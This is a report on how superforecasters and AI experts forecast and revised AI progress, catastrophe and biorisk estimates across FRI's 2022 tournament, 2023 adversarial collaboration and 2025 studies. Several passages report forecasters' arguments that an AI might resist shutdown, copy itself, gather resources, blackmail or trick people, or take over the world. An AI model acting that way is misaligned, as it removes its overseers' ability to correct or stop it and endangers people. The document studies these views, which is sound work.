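# How superforecasters and AI experts revised their AI forecasts after 2023

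## The 2022 tournament, the later panel and the starting gap

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come from people who study or build it. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how to make and use forecasts, has asked both these experts and superforecasters, people with a record of highly accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, how quickly AI will improve and how likely it is to kill a large part of humanity. Most of the evidence comes from two of its projects: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that began in mid-2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Their forecasts from that tournament are the baseline for judging whether either group has since changed its mind.

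Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a website for geopolitical forecasting. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, AI Impacts' review of research on the IARPA tournament, reports that superforecasters were on the right side of 50% almost all the time. But that research covers horizons of up to about three hundred days, and nobody yet knows whether the skill carries over to forecasts about the year 2100.

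### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 169 people: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or threats to humanity in general. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reverses the two counts. So does a companion post on AI risk, but there Hadshar also lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which is more than the 80 superforecasters the reversed counts allow.

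Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters known, led the project. His team's call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described groups that would mix superforecasters with subject experts, and questions that looked ahead less than three years, about ten years, and thirty years or more. Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts, wrote rationales (explanations of their numbers), and revised both in discussion with teammates. They made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

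Paying people for accuracy is simple when the answer arrives in two years, but it doesn't work when the answer arrives in 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described this problem before the tournament began. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. The closer those predictions came to the groups' actual forecasts, the higher the score. The organisers paid separately for good rationales, to reward participants who could persuade others and improve their forecasts.

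Reciprocal scoring measures how well someone knows other people's opinions, which has not been proven to indicate accuracy about the distant future. In the tournament, the best scorers were less worried about AI. The top fifth of AI experts (five people) put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters outscored experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

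The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds over four months of argument, despite the money offered for persuading others. On the date of advanced AI, however, the spread (standard deviation) of the superforecasters' central estimates shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%.

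There are two explanations for the stalemate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassing result is far enough off. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained about the format. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. Others pointed to the dropout rate, which was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The tournament's data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since everyone argued in the same format.

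### What the two groups forecast

The tournament's organisers defined an AI catastrophe as an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, and AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. Instead of defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), they asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists by a given year.

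The table gives each group's median forecast, which is the middle one when the group's forecasts are ordered from lowest to highest. "AI experts" here means only the tournament's specialists in AI.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 to 1 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 6.8 to 1 |
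| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 to 1 |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 to 1 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 to 1 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 to 1 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 8 | 9 to 1 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 25.5 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 12.2 | 1.2 to 1 |

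The number of people behind these medians varies widely by question. The questions on catastrophe and extinction were answered by 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts. About 30 superforecasters and five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so the experts' median of 9% for 2030 is the middle of five answers.

The teams' rationales help explain the risk forecasts. Participants who gave low forecasts argued that killing so many people would be logistically difficult, because millions live in very remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and humans would defend themselves. They also expected governments to regulate AI and operators to keep it away from critical systems. Those who gave high forecasts replied that an AI could use many methods, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They thought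 that companies would hand control to AI because doing so is efficient, and that an AI might act first to prevent people from shutting it down.

Superforecasters took AI risk seriously. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra \$10,000, or the time of a hundred new researchers, among the risks.

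Forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive depended heavily on how the question was worded. One item asked when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which a judge tries to expose the machine), answer questions across many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a classic Atari game quickly. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert 2046. After the tournament, the organisers ran a survey that involved no team discussion and did not pay for accuracy. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070, but they had earlier put the chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050 at about 21%. The two answers are hard to reconcile unless they expected Bostrom to apply a much lower standard for AGI.

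The follow-up survey also contained a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some other event has happened. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters who replied raised their forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' forecast fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, while the difference grew from 1.8 percentage points to 5. So the groups disagreed about what AGI would do, not only about when it would come.

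### Two ways to measure the gap

The gap between the groups was larger for AI catastrophe in percentage points, but larger for AI extinction as a ratio. Their forecasts for catastrophe by 2100 were 12% and 2.13%, a difference of 9.87 percentage points and a ratio of about 5.6 to 1. Their forecasts for extinction were 3% and 0.38%, a difference of 2.62 points and a ratio of about 8 to 1.

The choice between the difference and the ratio matters even more for changes over time. Suppose superforecasters moved from 2% to 4% and experts from 12% to 15%. The gap would widen from 10 points to 11 when measured as a difference, but narrow from 6 to 1 to less than 4 to 1 when measured as a ratio. The difference matters most to anyone weighing how many lives are at stake. The ratio shows more clearly how differently two groups read the same evidence, at least when the probabilities are small.

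Ratios are unreliable at both ends of the probability scale. The 200 to 1 ratio on extinction by 2030 is calculated from a superforecaster median of one in a million, and people are poor at telling tiny probabilities apart. In a companion survey, the public's extinction forecasts fell about a millionfold when the question used odds instead of percentages. When both forecasts are high, their ratio is always close to 1. On whether Bostrom will affirm the existence of AGI by 2100, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1, but superforecasters left a 25% chance that he would not and AI experts 13%, a ratio of nearly 2 to 1.

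Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that experts were six times as concerned as superforecasters about extinction and about twice as concerned about catastrophe. These widely repeated ratios come from the tournament's forecasts for all causes together (6% against 1% for extinction, and 20% against 9% for catastrophe), and the groups were further apart on AI alone.

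### The early questions resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and four of them measured AI progress. Three were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress, with superforecasters giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the institute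 also reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants' accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with their beliefs about long-run risk. The experts' better results on AI are therefore a reason to take their views on the pace of progress more seriously, but they do much less to settle whether 2% or 12% is the better forecast of catastrophe.

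### The panel that followed

The tournament was a single event, and its participants stopped updating their forecasts when it closed. For LEAP, a panel survey, the institute plans to question the same people roughly every month for at least three years. Each round, called a wave, has five or six questions.

The 339 experts in LEAP's first three waves came from four fields: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people a policymaker would be most likely to consult, so they listed highly cited researchers, contributors to leading models, prominent economists and think tank staff. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, many of whom had taken part in the institute's earlier research. Not everyone answers every wave. The second had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters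 and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Among the experts who replied, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. This movement tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. Top AI laboratories employed 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, and the overall results barely changed. However, weighting can only correct for traits that the researchers recorded.

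Experts receive \$2,000 and superforecasters \$1,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The prizes use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which penalizes a reported probability *q* by (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is *p* therefore expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. This incentive works only for questions that resolve while the panel is running, so LEAP mixes near dates with distant ones.

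Respondents also explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves they wrote 1.7 million words of rationales, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public.

The first three waves, in 2025, covered general AI progress, AI in science, and the adoption and social effects of AI. Later waves covered robotics, the economy, security and AI research. In 2026, the eighth wave covered the arrival of AGI, the ninth covered major risks, and the tenth covered possible benefits. The institute described the tenth wave in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

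Experts and superforecasters agreed on most questions in LEAP's first three waves, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. This is weak evidence that the two groups' views converged after the 2022 tournament, because LEAP surveyed different experts and its early questions were mostly about capabilities and adoption. In the tournament, the ratios between the two groups' forecasts were widest on catastrophe and extinction.

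### Changed minds and changed panels

A group's median forecast can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 12%, 15% and 20%, for a median of 12%. A second survey reaches five other experts, who for years have put it at 1%, 2%, 3%, 12% and 15%. The median is now 3%, and readers could wrongly conclude that experts have become far less worried. The median can also stay the same when people do change their minds, if they move in opposite directions.

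The remedy is to compare the answers of matched participants, who answered the same question in both surveys. LEAP first did this in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves. If the average for this group shifts, some of its members changed their answers. Matching also has a weakness, because people who stay in a panel for nine months may not resemble those who leave. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between LEAP's first and second waves, but by only 4% more in the third.

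When a survey repeats a question with a fixed end date, the new forecasts cover less time. A forecast for "by 2030" covered a little over eight years in October 2022 but only about four and a half in June 2026. A person who believed in the same small yearly risk throughout should have cut that forecast almost in half, without learning anything new about AI. The same person would cut a "by 2100" forecast by only about a twentieth, so the 2100 forecasts are easier to compare across surveys.

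LEAP's ninth wave allows a limited comparison of this kind for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) again defines catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of living people within five years. But the institute recruited these respondents separately from those of 2022 and asked them to forecast under stated assumptions about how fast AI progresses.

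## Eight weeks of structured debate in spring 2023

The 2022 tournament ended with the two groups still far apart, and many readers blamed its format. Some suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, while others thought that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their views. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two sides understood each other fairly well by the end but still disagreed enormously.

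### The two sides

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, all came from the tournament. Each had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for good rationales and a collaborative manner. The other 11 participants, the "concerned" side, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended the first candidates. The institute then searched more widely for people it expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%, including at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

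The institute picked people from opposite ends of the debate, so the gap between the two groups in this study is much wider than the gap between typical superforecasters and AI experts. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3%, which was probably too low to qualify for the concerned side.

Participants could work 3 to 10 paid hours a week. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics worked longer partly because they read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how advanced AI could transform the world, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. All participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's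 views.

In a survey at the end, both sides listed the best arguments for each position, and the lists largely matched. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned side's arguments left out the first one on the concerned side's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. People can also summarise an argument without understanding it well, but the study makes it hard to argue that the sceptics simply hadn't heard the case for worrying.

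### How far each side moved

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world's annual output stays below \$1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or its population stays below one million. This is far stricter than the tournament's definition of AI catastrophe.

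| Side | Starting median | Final median | Starting mean | Final mean | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The difference between the two groups' medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the ratio fell from 250:1 to about 170:1. The same people gave both sets of forecasts, so they did change their minds, but little of the movement came from the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because, after the release of GPT-4, politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than they had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some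 probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly but their mean fell, so there is little evidence that they moved towards the other side.

Such results are not unusual for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had joined other such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way. The 2023 participants also had no joint experiment to learn from, only arguments and the news from those two months.

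### Putting a number on a crux

The sides were unlikely to agree by May 2023, so the researchers asked what might bring them together later. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a participant's forecast of existential catastrophe, that would be resolved by 2030. With the participants, they came up with about 250 ideas. They turned the most promising into 33 questions on which each person spent about ten minutes, and chose four for about an hour's work.

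For each crux, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and their forecast of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated the forecast after a "no" from these figures and the participant's overall forecast. If the overall forecast is *p*, the chance of a yes is *c* and the forecast after a yes is *y*, then the forecast after a no must be *n* = (*p* − *cy*)/(1 − *c*) for the forecasts to be consistent.

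The value of information measures how much one person should expect to learn from the answer. It is the size of the change after a yes and after a no, each weighted by its probability:

*c* · D(*y*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) · D(*n*, *p*)

Here D(*a*, *p*) = *a* log(*a*/*p*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*)), a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The logarithms give more weight to changes among very small probabilities than subtraction would.

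Suppose someone puts existential catastrophe at 20%, sees a 35% chance that a crux question resolves yes, and would raise their forecast to 28% if it did. A no would lower the forecast to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the question's value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. The most this person could learn from any question is 0.217, the value of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The crux therefore provides about 2% of the maximum, roughly the same share as the concerned side's best questions.

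A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The forecasts below come from the median pair on this question, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

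| Forecast | Blake | Yael | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project finds these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential catastrophe, before knowing the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Existential catastrophe, after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Existential catastrophe, after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would drive the two further apart, and a no would bring them closer. To weight the two outcomes, the researchers took the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds of a yes, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected difference is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, from 22.7 to 21.48 points, because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it shrinks by 5.35%, and then reduced the 22.7-point difference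 by the same percentage.

Yael does not expect to become less worried, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes, average 22.9%, which is Yael's starting forecast. Anyone with consistent forecasts must likewise expect no change on average. Almost all of the expected narrowing comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that a yes is less likely.

### The best cruxes and the useless ones

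The METR question, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. No other question was the best crux for more than seven pairs. Yet for the median pair, resolving the METR question would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave a yes a 25% chance and would lower their forecast from 25% to about 23% after a no.

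Arithmetic also limits the effect of any crux. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already averages 0.1%. The researchers did not ask what would happen if several cruxes came out the same way, so the figure of about 5% applies to one question at a time. The combined effect of everything people learn by 2030 could be larger.

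For both sides, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, but their other top questions had little in common. The sceptics' top question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median forecast of AI extinction to at least 5% by 2030. Their second was about progress in technologies capable of wiping out humanity. The concerned side's top question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own forecasts. That side's second question was about war between major powers.

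If those alignment researchers did become less worried, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change theirs. One explained that these researchers thought very differently, so a change in their views was no reason to change one's own. Learning the answer would be expected to increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, because the answer is more likely to be no, which would make the concerned side more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant simply to follow their peers. If people whose judgement the participants trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would change the participants' minds too.

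Several popular topics were almost useless as cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their forecast of existential catastrophe if US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year, AI became a partisan issue, or a US law required tests of AI systems before release. AI solving a famous mathematical problem would matter little more. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned side 10%. The median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned side would be slightly less worried if it happened, at 20% compared with 23.75%.

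Even a major advance in AI might therefore not change forecasts of catastrophe. Participants also disagreed about how likely explosive economic growth was and what it would imply about the risk. The concerned side gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%, with no overlap between the two sides' ranges. If such growth occurred, ten people across both sides would consider an existential catastrophe more likely, eight would consider it less likely and four would not change their forecasts. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

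People may not be good at predicting what will change their minds, which is a reason to distrust these conditional forecasts. One question described two AI-caused disasters before 2030, the second much larger than the first. The concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe if these happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour, which was lower than their forecast without any such disasters. They also tended to expect that new AI policies would hardly affect their views, yet policymakers' growing attention to AI was the main reason they gave for changing their forecasts that spring.

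### Where the sides agreed

The two sides gave similar forecasts on some near-term questions. The concerned side gave a 65% chance that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs by 2030, and the sceptics gave 70%. Both gave a 5% chance of a widely accepted theoretical solution to the alignment problem. They disagreed much more about whether AI would show dangerous abilities, as in the METR question, and about what governments would do. The concerned side gave an 80% chance that the US would require testing before release, and the sceptics gave 10%.

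The sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar odds of "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. Doubt about AI's eventual abilities therefore cannot explain the sceptics' forecast of 0.12%.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

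| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The totals are close, but the concerned side put nearly all of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics put most of theirs later. The agreement also depends on counting outcomes much milder than extinction. The median probability of AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics.

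Several sceptics objected to being called sceptics. One called a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

### Why neither side gave way

Much of the remaining disagreement was about speed. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. Follow-up interviews helped explain why the sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but thought it would take another 350 years to replace humans in this role. They thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would be slow to master physical work. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost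 or a collective decision. The concerned group put that chance at 4%. They expected human-level AI to speed up AI research itself, and doubted that a dangerous AI would need robots when it could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it.

The two sides also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. To the sceptics, extinction required a long chain of events: someone builds an extremely capable AI, it acquires a goal that involves killing people, every safeguard fails, and it then kills everyone. Multiplying the probabilities of so many steps gives a small number. The concerned side argued instead that survival required many things to go right. They pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents, and saw no reason to assume that a less intelligent species would do well beside a more intelligent one. They also relied on instrumental convergence,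 the hypothesis that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Sceptics accepted that this was possible, but wanted to see it happen before giving it much weight.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned side relied on long theoretical arguments because of its position rather than its temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that this doesn't make such arguments more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their accuracy. That is a fair argument against being very confident in a high forecast. But the superforecasters' track record comes from short-range questions, and the institute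 had selected these superforecasters because their forecasts were already low.

The two sides also disagreed about how society would respond to AI. Sceptics thought that early accidents would frighten people into restricting AI or shutting it down, and that forecasters who concentrated on the technology overlooked this. The concerned side replied that commercial and political competition would push developers to take risks even if they knew the dangers. Views shifted most clearly on this question during the study, when three concerned participants decided that governments were responding better than they had feared.

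### The takeovers that the definition leaves out

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), a forum post by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues that summarised the study. He estimated that the study's definition of existential catastrophe captured only about a quarter of those he expected from AI takeover. His overall views were close to those of the concerned side, but he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. An AI could seize control of the world, kill billions of people and keep millions alive while the economy it ran grew rapidly. It could also gain power peacefully, by outcompeting humans until they owned and decided almost nothing. Neither would count as extinction or unrecoverable collapse.

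The researchers answered that they had first wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They could not find a satisfactory way to judge whether that had happened, and their advisers on the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

As a check, Rosenberg and colleagues had also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics. The researchers describe these forecasts as closer than those for existential catastrophe. That is true of the ratio, which was 32 to 1 compared with about 170 to 1 for the final medians, but the difference was larger, at 31 percentage points instead of 20. The two groups therefore disagreed about more than whether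 a few people would survive. But the question covered only mass deaths, so it could not show what either group thought of a takeover that left most people alive.

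## Two 2025 studies of how forecasts depend on AI milestones

The participants in the 2023 study barely changed their forecasts. They may have been stubborn, or that spring's news may have had little to do with what they disagreed about. Conditional forecasts made before the news arrives can help distinguish between these explanations.

A forecaster might put the chance of a disaster in 2028 at 2%, and the chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2026 at 25%. They say they would raise their disaster forecast to 5% if AI reached the milestone. To be consistent, they must lower it to 1% if AI misses the milestone, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. At the start of 2027, anyone can check whether they changed their forecast as they said they would. If AI reached the milestone and they still say 2%, they ignored the news, misjudged how much it would matter to them, or were reassured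 by something else. Staying at 2% after AI misses the milestone also needs explaining, though people notice this case less.

In the summer of 2025 the institute published two studies that used such forecasts. One was about biological risk, and the other, a joint project with METR, was about AI speeding up AI research.

### Language models and the risk of an epidemic

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The experts specialized in biosecurity or laboratory biology, not AI, and 27 of them had expertise in both fields. They included university researchers from leading molecular biology laboratories and staff of biosecurity think tanks.

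For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to forecast the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then described 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026. In one of them, AI matched the best of several teams of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and the median expert's forecast in that scenario was 1.5%. The paper describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

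Experts and superforecasters both expected such abilities to take until about 2030. They hardly disagreed about when AI would match the virologists, and the median respondent expected this only after 2030. But within months, by April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top team, at least five years earlier than both groups had expected. AI had probably also passed another of the study's milestones, on long written questions about biological threats.

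Respondents thought AI was unlikely to match the virologists by early 2026, so their risk forecasts could still rise a lot if it did. Someone who held both median views, a 0.3% risk overall and 1.5% if AI reached this milestone, could consistently give the milestone at most a 20% chance. If they gave it 5%, their forecast without the milestone would be about 0.24%. Missing the milestone should therefore barely lower their overall forecast, while reaching it should raise that forecast fivefold.

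The institute also asked how much precautions would lower the risk in a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% in that scenario, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were in place. The first was that AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). The second was that major economies require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Experts thus expected the two safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Someone who learned that AI had reached a dangerous milestone could therefore reasonably keep a low forecast if they also expected strong safeguards.

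### Forecasts after the virology milestone

If the respondents had judged their own reactions correctly, and nothing else had changed, the median forecast should have risen to about 1.5% once they learned of o3's result. A later survey provides a rough check. In August 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, approached the institute about a trial it was running. The institute then surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the survey's median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the experts' baseline before the milestone.

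The new question also counted outbreaks that caused at least \$1 trillion in damage, whatever the death toll, which should have raised the forecasts slightly. So there is no sign of a fivefold rise. But the later group had a different mix of people, and some of them may not have heard about o3's result. Others may have expected good safeguards, or may never have thought the test important. Only a second survey of the original 68 people could show whether they kept to their conditional forecasts.

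Active Site's trial allowed a better test of updating because the institute surveyed the same people before and after the result. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use language models available in mid-2025. The table compares the median forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three main tasks.

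| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents had expected language models to help a good deal, but the difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. The superforecasters' forecasts were closest to this result, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists', although with so few respondents these differences could be due to chance.

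Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and forecast the outbreak risk again. The result pointed to a lower risk, and 26 of them lowered their forecast, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast of these 65 people fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial's result may not explain the whole drop.

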